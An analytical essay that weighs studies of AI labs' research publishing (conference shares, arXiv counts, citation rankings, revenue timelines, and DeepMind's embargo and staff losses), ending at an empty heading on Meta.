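Coakley and colleagues studied all 56,800 papers in the main programmes of five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. They found that industry's share of the papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has shown "a notable decline" since. To identify industry papers, they gave the text of each paper to a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether at least one author worked for a company. They checked 160 randomly chosen papers by hand. In that sample, the model had identified 97% of the papers with a company author, and 93% of the papers it flagged had one.

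The researchers could not separate papers written only by company staff from university papers with a company co-author. Only 11 of the 400 papers they used to develop the method had no university authors, which was too few to test whether the model could identify such papers. The decline could therefore mean that companies write fewer papers of their own, or that their staff co-author fewer university papers.

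Company funding follows a similar path. Gnewuch and Ruas examined 49,811 papers at ten conferences and found that the share acknowledging a company as a funder rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They identified companies by hand among funders with at least ten papers, then used software to search for those companies' names among smaller funders. This method could miss a young company that had funded only a few papers, which matters in a field where new companies keep appearing.

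Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were leaving conferences for cheaper and faster outlets, such as preprints and their own websites. Their examples, Meta's report on its first LLaMA model and OpenAI's report on GPT-4, both came out in 2023, after the study's data end, so they can't explain the decline it measured. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention the pandemic, which made preprints more popular, and cost cutting at companies.

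Yamauchi and Katsurai found that company and university researchers co-wrote 1,919 papers at AAAI and IJCAI from 2010 to 2023. The share of these joint papers hardly changed until 2017, rose to a peak in 2020 or 2021, and then declined.

The companies on those joint papers were mostly outside the American frontier labs. Over the whole period, Microsoft Research Asia contributed to 612 and Alibaba to 544, while Google contributed to 57 and Meta to 98. The decline is therefore better evidence about companies' research in China than about Google, and no evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. University researchers led most of the joint papers, so the decline may reflect changes at universities as much as at companies.

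These studies use different measures and partly different conferences, but in all of them the peak came before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, so the race that followed cannot have started the decline. The simplest alternative explanation is that universities increased their output faster than companies did. The race may have deepened the decline later, but only Coakley and colleagues have figures for 2024.

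### Did the number of company papers fall too?

Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined since the peak, but the chart they cite for this shows percentages. They also publish the total number of papers for each year, and these totals show how far industry's share would have to fall before its number of papers fell as well. If $s_t$ is industry's share in year $t$ and $P_t$ is the total number of papers, industry published $s_t P_t$ papers. It published fewer in 2024 than in year $t$ only if

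$$\frac{s_{2024}}{s_t} < \frac{P_t}{P_{2024}}.$$

There were 12,026 papers in 2024. The last column below assumes, purely for illustration, that industry's share was 30% at its peak.

| If the peak was in | Total papers that year | Fall in share needed for fewer industry papers in 2024 | Share in 2024 if the peak was 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,620 | More than 70% | Below 9.0% |
| 2019 | 4,695 | More than 61% | Below 11.7% |
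| 2020 | 5,921 | More than 51% | Below 14.8% |
| 2021 | 6,616 | More than 45% | Below 16.5% |

For the number of industry papers to have fallen, industry's share would have had to drop by nearly half in three years, even with the latest possible peak. That could have happened, but "notable" would understate such a drop. Companies therefore probably had more papers at these conferences in 2024 than when their share peaked. The percentages cover only papers with experiments, which were 92% of the total, but allowing for this would move the thresholds by only a few points. Coakley and colleagues have released the model's answer for every paper, so an exact count could replace this estimate.

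A temporary dip is more likely. The conferences grew by only 6% in 2022, so a fall in industry's share from 30% to 28% would have reduced its number of papers. The total then rose by 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, so industry's number of papers could have risen even if its share had fallen a lot.

For the same reason, the funding figures don't show whether the number of industry-funded papers fell. Gnewuch and Ruas report that the industry-funded share fell by 14% in relative terms after 2020. Four of their ten conferences are also in Coakley and colleagues' data, and the total number of papers at those four grew by about 7% between 2020 and 2022. If the other six grew at the same rate, the number of industry-funded papers fell by about 8%. If the total across all ten grew by more than 16%, the number rose.

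The number of joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI almost certainly fell, because their share shrank while the two conferences' total barely changed, from about 2,240 papers in 2021 to 2,217 in 2023. But NeurIPS grew by 38% over the same two years, and companies may have submitted more of their papers there instead. A researcher choosing where to submit a good result would have had reason to pick the larger conference.

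### Company preprints have more than tripled

If companies have moved from conferences to preprints, their papers should still appear on arXiv. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 papers that arXiv listed under artificial intelligence from 2021 to 2025. They took the authors' employers from OpenAlex or the web version of the paper, then used the language model GPT-4o-mini to sort the employers into universities and companies. Where the employers were unclear, the model used the authors' email addresses. The method classified 93 of 100 test papers correctly.

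| Year | All papers | Company authors only | Company and university authors | Unclassified | Estimated share with any company author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,519 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 | 36% |
| 2022 | 14,804 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 | 35% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 | 32% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 | 35% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 | 36% |

The number of papers by company authors alone rose about 3.6-fold in four years, as did the total. Joint papers nearly tripled, and the true increase was probably larger because many joint papers were left unclassified. To estimate the missing numbers, the researchers read 50 unclassified papers from each year and divided the rest among the categories in the same proportions. The last column of the table uses their adjusted counts.

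The estimated share of joint papers barely moved, but each estimate comes from a sample of only 50 papers. In the 2025 sample, 30% were joint, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%, a difference of more than 4,000 papers. The dip in 2023 could easily be sampling error. The records for December 2025 are also incomplete, showing only 12 joint papers out of more than 3,000.

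Companies have therefore kept their share of preprints while losing share at conferences. This fits the suggestion that they now post papers without submitting them for review, but doesn't prove it. Hundreds of AI companies started between 2020 and 2025, so the companies posting preprints in 2025 may not be the ones that published at conferences in 2020. A frontier lab could also stop publishing altogether without visibly reducing a total of 10,000 papers.

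Preprints also vary in how much they disclose. Papers by company authors alone averaged 4.6 authors in 2021 and 7.7 in 2025, while the average for university papers rose only from 3.8 to 4.8. The standard deviation for the 2025 company papers was about 24 authors, so a few very long author lists must be pulling the average up. Many of these lists probably come from technical reports on large models, which can name hundreds of contributors. In an arXiv count, such a report counts the same as a full research paper, even if it leaves out the training method.

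Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether companies and universities work together as often as chance would predict. If a proportion $p_A$ of all authors are academics and the rest, $p_I$, work for companies, then $k$ authors picked at random include both kinds with probability

$$1 - p_A^k - p_I^k.$$

With a quarter of authors in companies, a random team of five would be mixed about 76% of the time. The actual proportion of joint papers was usually between 15% and 25%. The researchers' ratio of actual to expected joint papers stayed between about 0.23 and 0.37 in nearly every month. It would be below 1 anyway, because people mostly write with their own colleagues. The lack of a trend is more informative, since it means company staff did not withdraw from joint work with universities after ChatGPT, at least not in their preprints.

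### Companies document their papers more fully than before

Companies could keep publishing as many papers while putting less into each one. Coakley and colleagues tested this by recording whether each paper supplied seven things that help others to repeat the work:

- a link to the code
- a public dataset
- an account of how the authors divided their data between training and testing
- an outline of the algorithm in pseudocode
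- the hardware
- the software versions
- the experimental setup

For every conference and year, they noted whether university papers or industry-affiliated papers supplied each item more often.

University papers were usually ahead until 2017, and industry papers have been ahead more often since 2018. Over the whole period, industry papers were ahead in only 200 of the 377 comparisons that did not end in a tie, a lead that could easily be due to chance. The method also ignores the size of the gap, so a lead of one percentage point counts the same as a lead of thirty.

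At all five conferences in 2024, industry papers were more likely than university papers to explain how they divided their data, but less likely to share code. Code is the item that reveals most about how a method works in practice. Industry's good overall score therefore comes from details that are easy to disclose.

Coakley and colleagues' possible explanation is that companies stopped submitting the work closest to their products as AI became more profitable, which fits the economic argument for secrecy. The remaining papers may be "essentially academic research", whose authors lose little by documenting it well.

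This would raise industry's score without making companies more open. Suppose a company publishes 60 papers on harmless subjects, sharing code for 70% of them, and 40 on sensitive subjects, sharing code for 10%. It has shared code for 46 of its 100 papers. If it stops publishing the sensitive ones, its rate rises to 70% (42 of 60), although the remaining papers are no more open than before and outsiders learn less.

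The same figures would result if companies had adopted better habits. Code sharing across all the papers rose from 13% to 69% in ten years, and company researchers attend the same conferences and face the same reviewers as everyone else. The study also cannot measure the quality of what authors share, because it records a link to a code repository whether the repository contains everything or almost nothing.

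### Companies among the most cited papers

The research that labs have most reason to withhold should also be some of the most useful to others, so withholding it could show up first among highly cited papers. Stanford HAI sorts each year's 100 most cited AI papers by the type of organisation behind them. Industry had 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024.

That is a large change. If companies' chance of writing any given top paper had stayed at 18%, the probability of their writing six or fewer out of 100 would have been less than one in a thousand. Missing records are also a smaller problem here than in the larger counts. Stanford could determine the authors' sector for all but two of the top papers for 2022.

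However, the figure covers only papers that companies wrote without universities, because Stanford counts joint papers by companies and universities separately. Google alone had seven papers in the 2024 list, one more than the whole industry category, so at least one of them must have been a joint paper. Microsoft had five. Unless the two companies shared papers, at least half of their combined twelve were written with people outside industry.

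Part of the fall could therefore come from a change in who companies write with. If a Google team that used to publish alone adds a university professor, its paper no longer counts as an industry paper, although Google discloses just as much. The arXiv figures give little support to this explanation, since joint papers did not grow faster than company-only papers. But those figures cover all companies and all papers, and the few dozen researchers behind the most cited work may behave differently.

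The 2024 ranking will also change as papers gain more citations. This affects companies only if their papers gain citations more slowly than university papers, and these studies contain no evidence that they do.

Company research was unusually influential before the fall. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the typical industry-funded paper from 2018 to 2022 had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. They also calculated a citation preference ratio, which is a group's share of citations divided by its share of papers. The ratio for industry-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021.

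Money alone explains little of this. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133. The study reports this as 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correlation has to be squared to give that proportion, which is less than 2%. Companies also hire well-known researchers, publish software and datasets that others have to cite, and, in the years before 2023, released some of the most important models with a full description.

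Companies now have fewer papers among the 100 most cited, which is the best sign in these data that they publish less of their important work. Their share of notable models rose to over 90% over the same period, so they have not become less important to the field. But the ranking doesn't show whether the labs are keeping important papers unpublished, because companies would also have fewer papers in the top 100 if universities had written better ones.

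### What the frontier labs publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts individual labs' papers fractionally. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and six leading American universities.

Google DeepMind had 969 papers on this count and Microsoft had 369. OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62, or roughly one a month each. OpenAI's papers were by far the most cited, averaging 278 citations each, compared with 72 for Google DeepMind and 19 for Carnegie Mellon University, the most prolific university. A lab that publishes so few papers could greatly change what the field knows by withholding two or three a year.

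The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite press reports that the lab was holding back research to protect its competitive position. They also note that it had moved from pure research to developing Google's Gemini models, so its researchers may have had less time for papers.

Some of the fall is probably not real. The study also found notable declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no commercial reason to publish less, and AI preprints on arXiv grew by about half in the same year. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex, which supplied most of the records, was missing papers or authors' employers for 2024. Those gaps should affect universities and companies about equally, so the amount by which Google DeepMind's fall exceeded the universities' is better evidence of a change at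 the lab than the fall itself.

The gaps can be serious for small publishers. OpenAlex held no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected those from the company's website, and did the same for OpenAI. They did not do this for Meta, whose 64 papers are surely an undercount. They also missed the final version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all the OpenAI papers they included.

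The study is more reliable on what the labs write about. About 18% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 13% of the universities'. Companies increasingly concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, which here means the training that makes a finished model follow instructions and behave acceptably. Universities now publish most of the work on ethics and bias.

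Alignment research is a difficult case for the view that labs hide whatever would help competitors. The training that makes a model behave well also makes it a better product, and OpenAI's paper on following instructions described much of the method the company later used for ChatGPT. But OpenAI published it months before ChatGPT came out, when a chatbot had little obvious commercial value. Companies continued to publish more alignment papers after that, which a safety motive would explain better than a commercial one. However, these are only counts of papers, and a lab could publish many while omitting the techniques that matter most to its current model.

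Companies publish much less than universities about harm from products already in use. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and similar subjects, and found matches in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The gap varies widely by subject. Universities had about 2.3 papers for each company paper overall, but 53 papers to the companies' 8 on misinformation and 53 to 9 on medicine. On accuracy, which includes models making up facts, universities had 28 papers and companies had 24.

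A company gains customers by making its model more accurate, so accuracy is a natural subject for its researchers. It gains little by publishing evidence that its chatbot misleads people, and doing so may help someone who is suing it. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of the difference, along with a belief at the labs that catastrophic risks from future models matter more than present harms. The numbers would be the same whether companies never did the research or did it and kept it private. Universities would also publish more papers on medicine whatever the labs did, because they have medical schools.

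A simple count of papers may be of little use for at least one lab from 2026 onwards. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on a single day in October, more than ten times the number of papers that Strauss and colleagues credit to it over five years.

### What each study can and cannot show

| Study | Papers covered | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800 at five conferences, 2014–2024 | Industry's share has fallen since a peak in 2018–2021; industry papers document their methods about as well as university papers | The exact number of industry papers; whether companies wrote them alone; the output of any one lab |
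| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 at ten conferences, with funding trends to 2022 | The industry-funded share began to fall before ChatGPT | Anything after 2022; company work that names no funder |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | 20,549 at AAAI and IJCAI, 2010–2023 | Joint papers with universities declined at these two conferences after 2020–2021 | Trends at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR; papers by companies alone at frontier labs |
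| Maganur and Kejriwal | About 127,000 AI preprints on arXiv, 2021–2025 | Company preprints have at least tripled and kept a steady share | Which companies wrote them; how much each paper discloses; the authors' employers for about a third of papers |
| Stanford HAI | The 100 most cited AI papers of each year, 2021–2024 | Papers by companies alone became much rarer at the top | Whether companies moved to joint papers; the final ranking for 2024 |
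| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | Which subjects the labs publish on; a steeper fall at Google DeepMind than elsewhere in 2024 | How much of that fall comes from missing records; Meta's true output; research the labs kept private |

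## Did US labs publish less as their revenue grew?

The dates when labs changed their publication rules can help show why they did so, which industry-wide paper counts cannot. If revenue made the labs secretive, each lab should have tightened its rules after its own revenue rose. If competition did, labs with very different revenues should have tightened their rules at about the same time. The records are good enough to compare OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

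### What the labs earned

OpenAI's revenue grew from $28 million in 2022 to a rate of more than $40 billion a year in August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic started later and grew faster. Its revenue rate was $87 million a year in January 2024, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By the end of July 2026 the rate had reached $65 billion, about 750 times as much.

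These rates are annualised, meaning that a recent month or quarter is scaled up to a year. For a company growing this fast, they can far exceed what it has earned. The Next Web's *Anthropic is targeting an IPO the size of the largest ever* reports that Anthropic's revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against $787 million a year earlier. Four such quarters would make $46 billion, well short of the $65 billion rate a month later.

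OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud company, OpenAI books only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic books all of it, so the same sale adds more to Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's figures have also been unreliable. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the figure at $50 billion in October, $20 billion below earlier reports. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported no growth in the following two months and quarterly revenue nearly 20% below the company's projections.

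Reported profit is a misleading measure of Anthropic's commercial returns because it would show them collapsing during the company's best year. Anthropic lost almost $42 billion in 2025, but Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives a net loss of $80.7 billion from the company's share prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says this loss arose because Anthropic's rising share value forced it to revalue notes it had issued, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026.

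For Google and Meta, only company-wide revenue is available, and most of it comes from advertising. Epoch AI gathers revenue figures from company statements and press reports, mainly for companies that sell little besides AI.

### Four labs side by side

The table gives annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, except that OpenAI's 2022 figure covers the full year. The OpenAI figures for the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 are You and Bye's combined totals minus Anthropic's revenue. The figures for Meta and for Google's parent company, Alphabet, cover full years.

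| Year | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Publishes GPT-3's method and sells access to the model | Adds a review of papers on sensitive topics; $183bn | Publishes freely; $86bn | Founded in 2021 |
| 2022 | Launches ChatGPT in November; $28m | Publishes the method of its language model PaLM; $283bn | Releases its OPT models with a log of their training; $117bn | Builds Claude but does not release it |
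| 2023 | Launches GPT-4 and withholds its method; about $2bn at year end | Delays papers until products are ready; launches Bard and Gemini; $307bn | Releases the weights of Llama and Llama 2; $135bn | Launches Claude and says it generally withholds capabilities research; $87m in January 2024 |
| 2024 | Launches o1 and hides its raw reasoning; about $5.5bn | Launches open-weight Gemma; publishes AlphaFold 3, with code six months later; $350bn | Publishes a long paper on Llama 3; $165bn | Launches Claude 3; $1bn |
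| 2025 | Releases open-weight gpt-oss models; about $21bn | Imposes an embargo on some papers; launches Gemini 3; $403bn | Launches Llama 4 with no technical report; cuts its research group; $201bn | Launches Claude Opus 4 with a long safety document; $9bn |
| 2026 | Posts mathematics manuscripts and a loss curve; $50bn in November | Moves many AlphaFold authors to other work | Launches Muse Spark without weights | Publishes a limit on most models' training compute and a loss curve; $65bn in July |

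OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restricted what they shared, or explained that they were doing so, in February and March 2023. Google's annual revenue was then more than $280 billion, OpenAI had earned $28 million the year before, and Anthropic was only beginning to sell its chatbot. It is unlikely that all three reached some critical level of revenue within a few weeks of each other. ChatGPT's success a few months earlier is a much simpler explanation, although Meta also saw that success and still released Llama to researchers that February.

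The table has no row for papers because yearly counts for single labs are poor. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks companies' papers, patents and staff. Its *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* lists 11,213 AI papers for Alphabet and 3,032 for Meta as of December 2024, but these are ten-year totals, so they don't show when either company changed course. OpenAlex has yearly figures, but they are incomplete. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), a study of 25 companies, undercounted papers for 2021 and especially 2022 because one of OpenAlex's main sources had stopped adding new records in May 2021. A graph of any lab's output could therefore dip just before ChatGPT's release even if the lab had not published less.

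The gaps can also make a lab's output look much smaller than it is. Strauss and colleagues credited Meta with 64 papers on generative AI over about five years, while ETO lists 501 Meta papers on large language models alone from 2019 to 2024. Whole counting explains some of this roughly eightfold difference, but hardly all of it.

### OpenAI between GPT-3 and GPT-4

The change at OpenAI is easiest to see by comparing documents on two successive flagship models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, March 2023) describes GPT-4.

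| | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters, plus seven smaller versions | Withheld |
| Design | Number of layers, width, length of text it can read at once | A transformer; nothing more |
| Training data | Five sources, the size of each and how heavily training drew on it | Public data and data licensed from others |
| Computing power | About $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations | Withheld |
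| Training method | Batch sizes and learning rates | Text prediction, then training on human feedback; no details |
| Test results | Dozens of benchmarks | Benchmarks and professional exams |
| Risks | A discussion of misuse, bias and energy use | A long system card |

Even the GPT-3 paper left out some details. OpenAI called two of the five data sources "Books1" and "Books2" without saying which books they contained. But a well-funded competitor could still use the paper to build a similar model, and several did.

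The GPT-4 report is longer than the GPT-3 paper, with more about what the model could do and what might go wrong with it, but almost nothing about how to build it. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Competitors learned that such predictions were possible, which is valuable, but not how to make them.

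OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4 as its reasons. It said it planned to share more with outsiders who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness. The next day, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. His statement is unusually good evidence of motive, because a company gains nothing by admitting that its public-spirited reason was the weaker one.

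OpenAI had earned almost none of its revenue to date when it went from publishing a flagship model's method to withholding nearly all of it, and it has not gone back. Its 2022 revenue was about 0.06% of its annualised rate in November 2026. Revenue already earned therefore cannot explain the change. Expected revenue might, since Microsoft announced a new investment of billions of dollars in January 2023, two months before GPT-4.

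Later events do not show a steady move towards secrecy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model with open weights. Days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August, when its annualised revenue was $13 billion, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It published their design and weights but not their training data, and they were weaker than the models it sold. Competition seems to have pushed OpenAI towards this release, because a free rival had made a mid-range closed model less valuable.

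Counts of OpenAI's papers agree that it published less early on. ETO's *OpenAI* credits the company with 166 AI papers from 2015 to 2025, which averaged about 1,326 citations each, more than those of any other company it tracks. It also gives "growth" of −11% for 2020 to 2023. ETO's *Documentation* defines growth as the average yearly percentage change over three years. If $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the ratios of each year's papers to the previous year's, their average is 0.89, and

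$$\frac{\text{papers in 2023}}{\text{papers in 2020}} = r_1 r_2 r_3 \le \left(\frac{r_1 + r_2 + r_3}{3}\right)^3 = 0.89^3 \approx 0.70,$$

because three numbers with a fixed average have their largest product when they are equal. OpenAI's output in this database therefore fell by at least 30% over the three years. That sounds dramatic, but 166 papers in about ten years is only 16 or so a year, so a 30% fall may be about five papers. ETO could also have missed some of the work that OpenAI put only on its own website.

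### Google's first rule change

Google controlled its researchers' papers well before ChatGPT. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute with managers who wanted her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. Reuters reported the same month that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics. DeepMind, which then ran separately from Google's own AI researchers, said a committee met every two weeks to review projects, papers and collaborations in order to prevent harm (DeepMind, 2022).

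These reviews did not stop the two groups from publishing important work. Sifted cites an estimate by the search company Zeta Alpha that DeepMind produced 12% of the most cited AI papers of 2022, behind only Meta and Google. DeepMind had also been profitable since 2020, but it earned most of its money by selling services to the rest of Alphabet, which owned it and would not leave for a competitor. It therefore did not yet have a reason to hide its methods.

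Google became more guarded about publishing after ChatGPT came out. It declared a "code red" in late 2022 over the threat to its search business. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told researchers in February to hold back their work until Google had turned it into products. In April 2023, Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind.

Google disclosed less about its language model PaLM 2 than about its predecessor, PaLM. Its April 2022 paper on PaLM gave the model's size (540 billion parameters), the sources of its training data and the computing power used to train it. The technical report Google released with PaLM 2 in May 2023 left out the model's size and design. OpenAI had made the same change two months earlier.

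OpenAI and Google withheld nearly the same facts at nearly the same time, even though Alphabet's revenue grew by about 9% between 2022 and 2023 while OpenAI's grew many times over. If revenue growth had driven the labs' decisions, OpenAI should have become much more secretive than Google.

### The DeepMind embargo

In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules again. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of their story, researchers needed several approvals to publish, and generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive had to wait six months.

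The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Three former scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside OpenAI's GPT-4. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

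The worry that publishing helps competitors is commercial, but it could also be a safety concern. Hiding a poor result for Gemini is harder to justify on safety grounds, because a comparison with a better model would help customers without helping criminals. Withholding the papers about OpenAI's models is more puzzling, because a company interested only in winning customers would presumably publish them. DeepMind may have wanted to avoid a fight or worried about revealing a flaw that others could exploit.

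A six-month delay is long in this industry, where Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 after about five months. It does not suit every result equally, though. Suppose competitors find a withheld result independently after $\tau$ months on average, with the same chance of finding it each month. The chance that it is still a secret after a delay of $d$ months is

$$e^{-d/\tau},$$

and the expected loss from publishing it shrinks by the same factor. Take the earlier invented case of a paper that is worth $5 million to the lab but would cost it $30 million if published at once. If competitors would need three months on average, a six-month embargo reduces the expected loss to about $4 million, and the lab publishes. If they would need six months, the loss is still about $11 million, and the lab needs to wait nearly eleven months before publication pays.

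An embargo therefore releases results that others were about to find, but it is too short to protect the most original ones. To protect those, a lab has to refuse publication, which it can do under a rule requiring several approvals. A paper as original as the one that introduced the transformer would be more likely to be held back by the approval rule than by the six-month embargo.

Google was also slow to publish its Gemini 2.5 report, and in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

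### Language models and science at the same company

Comparing research areas within one company is a better test than comparing companies, because the parent company's revenue, managers and lawyers are the same. If commercial interest explains the secrecy, Google should have cut back on papers about language models and kept publishing science that it cannot easily sell.

Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. They counted only generative AI, so knowing whether the lab's output in biology, weather and mathematics held up would require a similar count for those fields. The best available evidence there is a handful of well-known projects.

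DeepMind kept publishing its weather research much as it had before ChatGPT, and this research doesn't help competitors build chatbots. It published its forecasting model GraphCast in 2023 and its successor GenCast in 2024, and released code and weights for both.

In 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its genetic sequence, and released the code. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, appeared in *Nature* in May 2024 without code. Scientists could use it only through a website with daily limits, and they protested. DeepMind released the code in November 2024, along with weights that academics could request for non-commercial use. Between the two papers, Alphabet had set up Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses these methods to discover drugs. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, told *Nature* that the lab had to balance scientists' access against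 Isomorphic's commercial work.

The contrast between the two AlphaFolds is more informative than the contrast between science and language, because both AlphaFolds are science. DeepMind became more guarded about protein research once part of Alphabet planned to make money from it, while its weather research stayed open. This fits the prediction that a lab withholds results competitors could use in products, whatever the subject.

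Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the 2025 rules. The embargo the Financial Times described would not cover AlphaFold, which is not a generative AI product. But the AlphaFold 3 episode, a year before the embargo, suggests she was right to expect less openness from DeepMind.

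Google also divides its language models this way. It keeps the weights of its strongest Gemini models private and releases those of a smaller family, Gemma, which passed 900 million downloads according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Stronger models are more useful to both competitors and criminals, so the commercial and safety explanations fit this division equally well. AlphaFold is clearer evidence of a commercial motive because Kohli gave that reason on the record.

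Recent staffing changes suggest that DeepMind is still doing science, but on different topics. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* summarises a Financial Times report of July 2026 that the company had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year. Some went to Gemini projects and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. If this team publishes fewer papers in 2027, the reassignments will be as good an explanation as new rules on publishing.

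### What secrecy may have cost DeepMind in staff

Researchers who value publishing should be more willing to leave a lab that restricts it. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%.

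Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. His researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. A former engineer told Fortune that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

The ratio of people joining to people leaving can fall because hiring slows or because departures rise. If 60 people join a lab in a quarter and 5 leave, the ratio is 12 to 1. If hiring then drops to 10 while 5 still leave, the ratio falls to 2 to 1, though nobody has become unhappier. If hiring stays at 60 but 30 leave, the ratio is also 2 to 1, but the lab has a serious problem. Zeki's ratio alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Its data also come from public information, so they miss people who don't announce their jobs.

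The timing also fits poorly with the idea that people left because of publication restrictions. Google told researchers in February 2023 to delay papers, and the high ratio of 12 to 1 dates from the following quarter, so if the first restriction upset people, they took a while to leave.

The destinations of researchers who left DeepMind are stronger evidence against the idea that they left mainly for the freedom to publish. Of those who left in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic has withheld its capabilities research since it began selling Claude, and OpenAI does not describe how it trains its flagship models. Researchers who mainly wanted to publish would be unlikely to choose Anthropic. Anthropic also had the highest ratio of arrivals to departures in 2025, at 22 to 1, compared with 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 3 to 1 for Meta.

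Money is a better explanation for this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before their stock market listings, and Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by May 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports other grievances from current and former staff, including 60-hour weeks, frustration that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its release dates, and distant leadership. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against a deal that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and a member of the AI safety team resigned over the deal.

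Google disputed parts of this. A spokesperson said that staff regularly move between technology companies and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. DeepMind still hires more people than it loses, and it is gaining specialists in robotics and in machine learning for science. Its losses are concentrated in language models and in systems that also handle images and sound, the fields whose specialists competitors most want to hire. Language models account for 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners.

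Publication rules could still have mattered to some researchers. Thirteen of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have left, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the work and went to Anthropic. If AI researchers resemble life scientists, among whom the most able value publishing most, departures caused by a restrictive policy would look exactly like departures caused by a bidding war. Interviews in which leavers ranked their reasons would help separate the two causes.

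### Meta's retreat from open models

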